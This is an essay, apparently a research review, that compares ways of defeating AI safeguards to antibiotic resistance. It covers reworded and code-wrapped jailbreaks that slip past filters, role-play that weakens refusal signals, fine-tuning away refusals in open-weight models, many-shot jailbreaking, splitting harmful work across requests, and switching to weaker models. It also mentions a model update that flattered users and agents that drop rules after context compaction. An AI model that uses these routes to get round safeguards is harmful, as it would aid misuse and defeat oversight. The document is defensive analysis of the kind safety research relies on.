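GuardrailAgent can be used to test this because its input check has two stages. The first compares a request with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, a language model compares the request with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. Chang and colleagues had another model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts to look less like the known ones.

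After rewording, 232 prompts got past the comparison with known jailbreaks, but only 48 of them also got past the comparison with methods of attack, and 20 of those jailbroke the model. The original prompts had succeeded more often. Of these, 99 (about 6.9%) got past the whole input check and 4.9% jailbroke the model, compared with 3.3% and 1.4% after rewording. The input check must therefore have caught at least 50 or so reworded prompts that it had missed in their original form.

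This is what collateral sensitivity would look like, but the cause is uncertain. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording may have removed features that made the prompts effective. That could explain why 42% of the prompts that got past the check jailbroke the model, down from about 71%, but not why the check caught more prompts. Some of the change may be chance, because a language model makes part of the decision. The researchers also designed the rewording only to get past the comparison with known jailbreaks, and an attacker who could test prompts against both stages might find wording that gets past both.

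### Refusal inside one network

The comparison with target alteration fits refusal training less well. The same network must interpret a request and detect that it is harmful, so a disguise has to prevent detection while leaving the request interpretable. Mismatched generalisation would explain how this can happen, but it is a hypothesis about training and doesn't show what a model detects in a particular request.

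Researchers can partly observe this. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. If researchers average these states over many requests, they can calculate

harm direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests.

The further a new request's state lies along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Researchers can find a refusal direction in a similar way.

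The two directions are different. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's states at the end of the user's instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model complied. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, the states grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. They then asked models whether certain harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing a model's state along the harm direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction usually didn't. Either push could make the model refuse a harmless request.

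Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used these directions to compare successful jailbreaks of three kinds on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewording by another model | suppressed | present | strong |
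| Request written as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The request written as code is the best match for target alteration. The model understood it well enough to give a harmful answer, yet before answering it registered the request much as it would a harmless one. A single network can therefore understand a request without recognizing it as harmful, as the comparison requires. Rewording fits less well, because the refusal signal was present and the model complied anyway, so loss of recognition can't be the whole explanation.

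A disguised request can produce an answer in plain language, and the harm signal then returns as the model processes its own words. This has no good parallel in bacteria, where an altered ribosome stays altered while the cell grows. Chua and colleagues think the signal usually returns too late to change the course of the answer, but an output filter can still use it.

The class of an attack also depends on which safeguard it defeats. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads a model's own harm signal and tested it on persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model Qwen2. It identified 75% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, identified 17.8%. For most of these prompts, then, the model's own signal registered the harm but the filter missed it. Target alteration describes how they got past the filter, but not why the model answered.

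### What MLCommons found

In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, which gives some idea of how much disguises achieve against refusal training. The increase was much larger in MLCommons's previous test, at 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the difference as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

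The average combines kinds of attack with very different success rates. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Encoding and perturbation are the clearest cases of disguise, but their rates were only about one to four percentage points higher than the rate without an attack. Direct overrides, which may belong under inactivation, were no more effective.

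One possible reason is that the weaker models couldn't decode the encoded requests. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for such attacks. A model below it misreads the request and answers harmlessly, while a model above it may comply unless its safety training covered that form. An encoded request that a model can't read is like a target altered so much that it no longer works. This explanation is less convincing for perturbation because the request stays in fairly ordinary language. The models probably understood most of those requests and recognised them as harmful anyway. MLCommons withholds each model's results by category, so outsiders can't check whether encoding worked better on the stronger models.

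Wrappers are hard to classify because they can leave every word of the request readable while making it look like a different sort of task. Chua and colleagues tested an attack that resembles a wrapper, in which the request is written as code, and it suppressed the harm signal. If other wrappers do the same, some disguises work very well against refusal training, and the low rates apply only to disguises that change spelling, wording or characters.

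The choice of requests affects how far these rates apply elsewhere. MLCommons screened about 12,000 requests on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It then favoured those that most of the models handled safely, so that the attacks would have refusals to overcome. The largest increases were for the hazards that the models handled best without an attack. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

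Maple and colleagues say the large increases occurred because the models no longer recognised the requests once an attack had repackaged them. That would be target alteration, but the benchmark measured only the models' answers. The same pattern would appear if the models recognised the requests and answered anyway, because in both cases an attack can remove more refusals for the hazards that had more to begin with.

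The scoring may also favour role-play. For most hazards, the benchmark counts an answer as unsafe if it gives actionable help or if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A model that stays in character and approves of a crime can therefore give an answer that counts as unsafe without telling the user anything useful.

The automated judge made many mistakes as well. When MLCommons compared it with human labels, it had passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, the measured rate would be

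measured rate = 0.836 × true rate + 0.379 × (1 − true rate).

Even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would then score 37.9%, which is higher than the published rate for role-play. The judge must have made far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labelled answers, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The formula therefore can't correct the published rates. The human labels are also limited because one person assigned most of them. If the judge flags safe role-play answers more often than safe answers to encoded requests, some of the gap between those categories comes from the judge's errors.

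### Role-play and legitimising frames

A role-play prompt can state the harmful request openly and change only its setting. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested whether models still detect the harm. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and gave both to four open-weight models, plainly and inside four role-play frames. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of the framed ones.

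The researchers measured the difference between a model's states for the harmful and harmless requests, once over the request itself and once where the answer was about to begin. They then calculated how much of this signal survived the role-play:

signal kept = part of the role-play signal that lies along the plain signal ÷ size of the plain signal.

A value of 1 means the signal kept its full strength in its original direction, and 0 means none of it remained in that direction. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the later layers of three models kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the signal over the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the response began. When the models refused anyway, they kept 0.26 to 0.30 at that point. Role-play therefore weakened the signal at the start of the response in both cases, but more when the attack worked.

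To test whether the lost signal mattered, Chowdhury and colleagues restored it without changing the prompt. At some settings, this made the models refuse every request they had previously answered. Removing the signal from plain harmful requests had the opposite effect, and at one extreme the models stopped refusing 96.8% of them. The exact figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers used the same requests to find the signal and to test the changes. Related changes also worked on requests kept aside for testing, but they could make a model refuse harmless requests too. Gemma refused harmless requests 87.4 percentage points more often.

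For three of the models, the plain prompts included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could have affected the comparison. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence against classing role-play as target alteration when the safeguard is refusal training. The model detects most of the harm in the request, which is the equivalent of binding, but that detection has less effect on the answer. A separate filter may still miss a request in a harmless-looking setting, and against that filter the same prompt can be target alteration.

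### Target protection as a closer fit

Role-play may more closely match target protection, the mechanism by which TetM rescues the ribosome from tetracycline. *Target protection as a key antibiotic resistance mechanism* (Wilson, Hauryliuk and Atkinson, 2020) reviews such cases. MIMS's summary of the review, *High profile review publication on antibiotic resistance*, describes three ways a protective protein can work: competing with the drug for space, changing the target's shape so that the drug comes off, or restoring the target's function while the drug stays bound.

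Role-play most resembles protection in which the drug stays bound, because the model registers the harm but answers the request anyway. *Following the Central Dogma* notes that protection is temporary, and *Emerging antibiotic resistance by various novel proteins/enzymes* adds that it requires sustained or repeated contact. A persona also seems to act repeatedly. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a model can begin to refuse and then drift back towards the harmful answer, because the persona in the prompt keeps influencing it as it writes. In Falcon-Mamba, a model with a different architecture from most chatbots, strengthening refusal alone helped but didn't stop the attack, and suppressing the persona alone left the attack's success rate at 79.5%. Doing both reduced it to 17.5%.

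The comparison between role-play and target protection fails because they act on different things. A protective protein such as TetM attaches to the drug's target. If the request corresponds to the microbe and the model's refusal to the drug, then the target is whatever marks the request as harmful. Role-play leaves that unchanged and acts on the refusal. This is closer to inactivating the drug, except that the model refuses as usual once the role-play is removed. Role-play therefore has no clear place among the four mechanisms, and neither does TetM, though for a different reason.

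Some microbiologists avoid the problem with TetM by counting target protection as target modification, as *Recent Advances in Antimicrobial Resistance* does with the Qnr proteins that protect gyrase. A similarly broad class of jailbreaks could include both disguised requests and role-play, but it would group attacks that need different remedies.

The defence that Chua and colleagues propose, also called HARC, shows this difference. It trains a model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, which should help only if the model already detects some harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of an attack based on fiction from 24.5% to 1.0%, but requests written as code still succeeded 29.0% of the time, down from 35.0%. The success rate of rewording fell from 47.0% to 6.0% even though rewording had suppressed the harm signal in the request, probably because the refusal signal was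 already present and the harm signal returned during the answer. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence. They suggest including requests written as code when measuring the harm and refusal directions, so that training covers the disguise. This is the same remedy as updating a filter with new spellings, and it would do little about role-play, where the model already detects the harm.

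## Whether safeguards can be inactivated or bypassed

A β-lactamase inactivates a penicillin molecule by leaving it permanently unable to bind. A true counterpart in AI would destroy or change the safeguard itself. Role-play doesn't do this, because the refusal it weakens returns once the role-play is gone. In bypass, the safeguard keeps working, but someone reaches the same end by a route it doesn't cover.

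### Instructions to ignore the rules

Direct overrides, which are prompts that tell the model to set its rules aside, sound most like inactivation. But a successful override doesn't switch the safeguards off, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The model refuses as before for the next user, and for the same user in a new conversation.

An override is a poor match for a β-lactamase, even if each conversation counts as a separate dose of the drug. The dose comparison has some force, because a hosted model starts each conversation with its refusal training intact, just as a β-lactamase leaves the penicillin in the pharmacy untouched. But an opened penicillin molecule stays open after the enzyme releases it, whereas an override has an effect only while the model is still processing its text. When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the weakened harm signal in role-playing models, the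 models refused again with the same prompt in place, so the role-play had not destroyed their ability to refuse. The experiment concerned role-play, but an override also leaves the weights unchanged.

The remedy for inactivation doesn't carry over well. The second drug that protects some penicillins disables the enzyme and leaves the penicillin unchanged. A developer might respond to overrides by training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, but that changes the refusal itself, so it is closer to a new drug than to an addition to the old one. Overrides are therefore a weak match for inactivation. In the MLCommons test, they were no more effective than small disguises.

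A prompt is even less likely to inactivate a hosted filter, because scoring text doesn't change the filter. The MLCommons taxonomy has no class for attacks that alter a filter. When attackers can only send text, almost none of their attacks count as inactivation.

### Models that run without filters

Some developers publish filters alongside a model's weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, still describes such filters as worthwhile because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other companies something to build on.

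Running a model without a filter is not inactivation, or resistance of any kind. Microbiologists measure resistance by exposing a microbe to the drug, and bacteria that multiply in a patient who has stopped taking it may be fully susceptible. A request can likewise be tested on a system with the filter running. If the filter would block the request, its success elsewhere shows only that the filter was missing.

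This affects how to read published safety scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on December 1, 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker. That is a sensible way to estimate risk, but a gap between an open-weight model and a proprietary one may come from weaker refusal training, the missing classifiers, or both, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

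### Refusals removed from open weights

Further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for FAR.AI, counted roughly 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. Once someone publishes such a model, anyone who can run it can use it without doing the training themselves.

If the request is treated as the microbe, removing a model's trained refusals is closest to inactivation, because the refusals no longer work. Bacteria that make β-lactamase can also protect susceptible neighbours by destroying the penicillin around them. Similarly, a person who publishes a model without refusals helps people who could not have removed the refusals themselves.

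The roles in the analogy fit less well here because the request did not remove the refusals. Inheritance also fits poorly, since people copy and pass on the altered model rather than the request.

Treating the model as the microbe solves both problems and makes the change look like target alteration, or like loss of the target if little of the safety training's effect survives. However, a bacterium with an altered gyrase survives the next dose of ciprofloxacin, whereas the altered model would probably learn to refuse again if someone repeated the safety training. Developers routinely give this training to models that rarely refuse to begin with. The altered model would be as susceptible to the training as before, so its earlier change would be closer to a relapse after treatment than to resistance.

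Inactivation is the better label because it correctly describes what happened to the safeguard, even though the request did not cause it. The label applies whether or not anyone intended the change. Tse and colleagues report that further training on harmless, commonly used data can also wear down a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could inactivate a safeguard by accident.

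Nobody can recall the altered copies either. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They add that OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Training that resists tampering

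Chemists responded to the early β-lactamases partly by designing penicillins, such as methicillin, that those enzymes could hardly break down. If removing refusals is a form of inactivation, the equivalent remedy is a safeguard that further training can't easily remove. Researchers call this property tamper resistance.

A safeguard's vulnerability is a matter of degree, as drug resistance is. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make undoing them laborious enough. The usual measures of that work are the number of training steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once, and the number of tokens of training text.

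Refusal training does badly by these measures, as do methods that try to make a finished model forget what it knows. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best held for only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed durable safeguards as an open technical problem and warned that the tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

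Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start works better. Developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining text, a method called data filtering, which is separate from the filters that score requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, they used a classifier to recheck some flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They tested the models with biology questions that are harmless themselves but indicate whether a model knows things relevant to weapons.

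The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, more than ten times as much as the defences that O'Brien and colleagues applied to finished models withstood. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

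This result is impressive, but data filtering doesn't make refusals any harder to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably limit knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It can fail even for knowledge, and one version had little effect on gpt-oss. An attacker can still inactivate the refusals of a model trained on filtered data, but gains less because the model has less dangerous knowledge. The β-lactamase comparison suggests making refusals harder to inactivate, as a drug can be made harder for the enzyme to destroy, but data filtering, the defence that has worked best, instead reduces the reliance on refusals.

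Data filtering also depends on labelling documents correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, argue that labelling is expensive at scale and that even a few mislabelled documents could become dangerous as models learn more from less text. They work on an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, which can then be removed.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called GRAM. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but training updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, or keep it in a version for vetted laboratories. With four modules,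 each kept or deleted, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 different models.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that knowledge removed by deleting a module was about as hard to restore as knowledge excluded by data filtering. The method, GRAM, also matched data filtering's performance at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and doesn't use the method in Claude. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge for any method to separate.

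The newest of these defences adds active suppression to data filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of four sizes on text from which they had removed the most medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction, so that the model became worse at predicting them. They then counted how much further training on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model, and calculated

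relative resistance = tokens needed after the defence ÷ tokens needed after data filtering alone.

For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, suppression raised the requirement from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, a relative resistance of about 20. For the smallest model, relative resistance was about 3. A standard unlearning method, applied to the finished model, never achieved a relative resistance above 1.5. The loss in performance was modest, though the suppressed model did somewhat worse than the filtered one on general questions and on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

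A twentyfold increase can still be small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion for the largest model, so 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the original training. Data filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens in their study but withstood 300 million in the one by O'Brien and colleagues. Multiplying the 300 million by 20 would be a mistake, because the studies used different models and subjects, and predicting medical papers is a different test from answering biology questions.

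Tamper resistance matters only if overcoming it takes more than an attacker can spend, just as drug resistance defeats a treatment only when overcoming it would take more than a safe dose. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether finding suitable training text is much of an obstacle. This is less worrying for the largest models, which Tse and colleagues say require substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. But these models also have the most dangerous knowledge, so a well-funded attacker remains a problem.

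Because no one can recall published weights, Tse and colleagues focus much of their discussion on the decision to release them. They describe how Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

The closest match for bypass is a weakness in data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if it came with the question, for example through a search tool. The model had not learned the subject and would fail again without the supplied text. It relied on an outside source, like the streptococci that take folate from their host while a drug blocks their own production.

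This comparison passes all three tests, with the model as the microbe, data filtering as the drug and the model's own store of knowledge as the target. The causal step is right because filtering still removes the stored knowledge, but the model no longer needs it. The remedy carries over too, because the defender must also block the second route, the model's use of the supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It helped, but Casper and colleagues add that further training could undo it.

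Like the streptococci, the model depends on an outside supply, so someone has to have the documents or a tool that can find them. A person who already has the documents gains less from the model. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test, on complex real-world tasks, comparing a large model that only looks a subject up with one that knows it. They suspect the knowledgeable model would do better, since human experts search their own fields more effectively than novices do.

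### Switching to a less protected model

A simpler route, open to far more people, is to take a refused request to another company's model. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how much easier that can be. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with its predecessor's rather than a competitor's. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models and estimated what an attacker with its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain.

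| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain; $24 in the cyber domain alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The higher figure, $14,000, is more than 240 times the lower, $58. Both are costs of searching for an attack, not market prices, and assume an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so "none found" means only that the two strongest models withstood those it ran. The later jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this narrow reading. Models still differed widely in Gray Swan's November competition, where participants broke the easiest model about 38 times as often per attempt as the hardest.

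An attacker who can choose freely faces roughly

cost of getting help = the lowest cost among models that can do the task.

By FAR.AI's figures, an attacker who can choose among frontier models would pay $58 to break the weakest one, even if Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI therefore argues that the whole field's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. Refusals by stronger models still have some value, because an attacker who has to try several services may give up or attract attention before finding a weak one.

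A bypass also requires a substitute that can do the task. A substitute enzyme rescues a bacterium only if the enzyme makes folate, and an attacker can get around a refusal by switching to a less protected model only if that model is capable enough. Zhu and colleagues found that an attacker would have gained more from a jailbroken Opus 4.6 than from free use of Sonnet 4.5. Casper and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025, put the best open-weight models six to twelve months behind the frontier. If only the newest models can do a task, there may be no bypass until other models catch up.

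### Defeat or limited reach

Switching models resembles bypass in its causal step, because the first model's safeguard is intact and the attacker has stopped depending on that model, but the roles fit less well. If the request is the microbe, Claude Fable 5 killed it by refusing. The attacker then sent another copy to Grok 4.5, which never had Anthropic's safeguards, much as a susceptible bacterium might spread to an untreated patient. The request would presumably fail again if sent back to Claude Fable 5, so it is not resistant by the check that applies to missing filters.

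An attacker who switches models still has to get past any safeguards the second model has. If a disguised request gets past them because the model doesn't recognise it, the attack is target alteration against that model. Switching determines which safeguards the attacker faces but adds no new mechanism.

If the attacker's whole project were treated as the microbe, nearly every attack would count as bypass, and the category would no longer separate one kind of attack from another. The project does survive the first refusal, as the analogy requires, but rewording the request, using role-play and downloading a model without refusals are all other ways to complete it.

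Switching is better described as evidence of a safeguard's limited reach than as a defeat of it. If Anthropic responded by retraining Claude Fable 5 to refuse more firmly, it would be changing a safeguard that had worked, and the model would probably turn away more legitimate users.

The remedy for bypass, blocking the second route, does carry over to AI, where the useful repairs are to the other models. FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of attacks that every frontier model should withstand, using only defences that other developers already use. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A company can't impose the standard on its competitors, so this remedy, unlike a combination of drugs, needs cooperation or regulation.

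People can also spread harmful work over several requests that each look harmless. A filter that scores one request at a time may correctly pass every one, because the harm lies in the combination, which the filter never receives. This is again a limit of reach. Monitoring that covers an account's whole history does receive the combination, so if it misses the harm, the failure is closer to target alteration. The classification therefore depends on how much of the work each safeguard can examine at once. For the same reason, MLCommons's fragment assembly, which puts all the pieces in a single prompt, does not count as bypass for an input filter that reads the whole prompt.

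## Whether reduced accumulation has any counterpart

Reduced accumulation, whether by slower entry or by efflux, depends on quantity, because a high enough dose would still stop the bacterium. A safeguard could fail in the same way only if it had a dose that someone could raise or lower, a boundary it had to cross, and a level it had to reach inside that boundary to work.

### Thresholds without a dose

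A filter that scores a single exchange acts only above a certain threshold, as a drug acts only above a certain concentration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets that threshold for its cybersecurity classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find software flaws, which could help an attacker or a defender. They also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

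Widening the margin is a little like raising a dose, as is lowering a spam filter's threshold. But a filter's score measures how harmful the request looks, whereas the minimum inhibitory concentration is an amount of drug. Running the same filter again on the same text normally gives the same score, while a second dose of penicillin increases the amount of drug in the patient. The filter also receives the text directly, so it has no boundary to cross. If a harmful request scores too low, the filter has failed to recognise it, which is closer to target alteration.

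Reduced entry has no counterpart among AI safeguards. A filter that a service doesn't run is like a drug that was never given, and the effects of refusal training are already in the model when a request arrives, so the request can't keep them out.

### Evidence that builds up about a user

Monitoring looks more promising, because evidence does build up over many exchanges. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and that a filter's score for that one exchange can't show which.

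To tell such cases apart, Anthropic has a model summarise each exchange in a few hundred tokens, though the exchange itself may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one input, which a model uses to write a report, usually about a single user. The report rates the potential harm and cites particular exchanges so that staff can check them. Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of the exchange summaries accurate enough to decide whether an exchange was harmful. If staff confirm a violation, the company may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

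Other monitors work within one conversation. One type, tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives and makes a new rating of the malicious intent of all the tasks together, instead of adding to a running total. OpenAI also has a monitor for models that work alone for long periods, though it checks the model's conduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that this monitor reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user.

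Evidence can also carry over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's internal tests of cases spanning several conversations, the updates that included these notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

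How much evidence can build up depends partly on what a company may keep. Anthropic required customers to let it hold their Fable data for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this retention let it investigate jailbreaks and limit their effects. Some businesses can't accept such terms. For them, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related exchanges without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. Anthropic has since developed a way for business customers to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, as Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

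Evidence about a user grows with each suspicious exchange, prompts action once there is enough, and shrinks when records expire, much as a drug's level in a patient rises with each dose and falls between doses. But the drug comes from the doctor, while the evidence comes from the user's own conduct. An antibiotic enters even harmless gut bacteria, whereas a user who does nothing suspicious produces very little evidence, however long the monitoring lasts.

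Evidence doesn't stop a harmful request by itself, because the developer has to act on it. Collecting evidence is more like diagnosis, in which a doctor gathers test results until they justify treatment. Having too little evidence to act on is like a late diagnosis, where the microbe hasn't resisted anything because treatment hasn't begun.

### Dilution or learning in long inputs

Refusals can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short conversations than in extended ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested this with a simulated user who kept pressing after a model refused. The share of safe responses fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh turn. In a much longer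 test of gpt-oss-20b, the simulated user's messages generally became safer after 30 to 40 turns, but the model's responses did not. The latest message therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour, though according to the paper this doesn't make the accumulated conversation the only cause.

One possible explanation is dilution, which sounds like a fall in concentration. As a model produces each token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it has already processed. If it divided its attention evenly, a rule of 50 tokens would get 5% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in a text of 100,000. *StateGate* (2026), a paper about AI agents that carry out long tasks, turns this idea into a formal assumption. Let q be the chance that an agent acts on a particular rule. Under the assumption, q approaches zero as the text grows without limit. If the agent has m rules, each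 with the same independent chance, then

chance of following every rule = qᵐ.

With q = 0.9 and ten rules, the chance is about 35%. The paper assumes dilution instead of measuring it, and real models don't spread their attention evenly.

The other explanation is that the model learns from what it reads. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, studied long inputs that contain many examples of undesirable behaviour, and found that their effect grows with the number of examples according to a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in a small Llama model. It has roughly the form

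−log(probability of the harmful answer) = C × n⁻ᵃ

where n is the number of examples, and C and a are positive constants. Each doubling of n reduces the left side by the same proportion, so the harmful answer becomes steadily more likely.

Schaeffer, a co-author of the 2024 study, says that learning from harmless examples often follows the same law. This is good evidence that the model is learning, since dilution would not explain the match. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also describes the effect as adaptation to the input and proposes counteracting it with a single example of safe behaviour.

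The evidence on long inputs in general is mixed. Dilution should occur whatever the extra text contains, but learning depends on the content. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* and found that length mattered most and that the content didn't need to be harmful. This favours dilution, or some other weakness in how models handle long texts.

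*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) also attributes the weakening to dilution, but some of its results don't fit that explanation well. Gamage gave 12 models harmless formatting rules during a long software task. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a rule against bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, yet the model always followed a rule to include an incident number. Simple dilution should have weakened compliance with both rules. In two other models, Gamage compared added technical material with neutral filler of similar length and found that the material's content accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), some models refused more often when the researchers added text, which is also hard to explain by simple dilution.

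In-context learning is therefore the better explanation when the input is full of examples, but the cause is still uncertain for other long inputs. In-context learning doesn't match reduced accumulation, because it adds a competing influence without removing anything. Dilution is a closer match, but it could apply only to rules written in the input, because refusal training is stored in the weights, which don't change as a conversation gets longer.

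The remedies only slightly support the comparison. Schaeffer reports that further training raised the number of examples an attack needed, much as a higher dose requires more resistance, but the power law still held. Changing the prompt, which is not like raising the dose, worked better and in one case cut the attack's effectiveness from 61% to 2%.

### Rules that agents lose

Efflux requires a continuing process that removes the safeguard from the place where it acts. The nearest public case happens by accident when AI agents work on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When an agent's history approaches the limit, its software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the history, and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that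 each compaction works on the output of the one before, so repeated rounds can only lose more of the original information.

Compaction summaries often leave out rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs and gave them three rules, which were not to copy the original, use the internet or submit unoriginal work. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents' instructions for the summary asked for constraints to be kept. If every round had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. The loss may have been slower because the models differed, since GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

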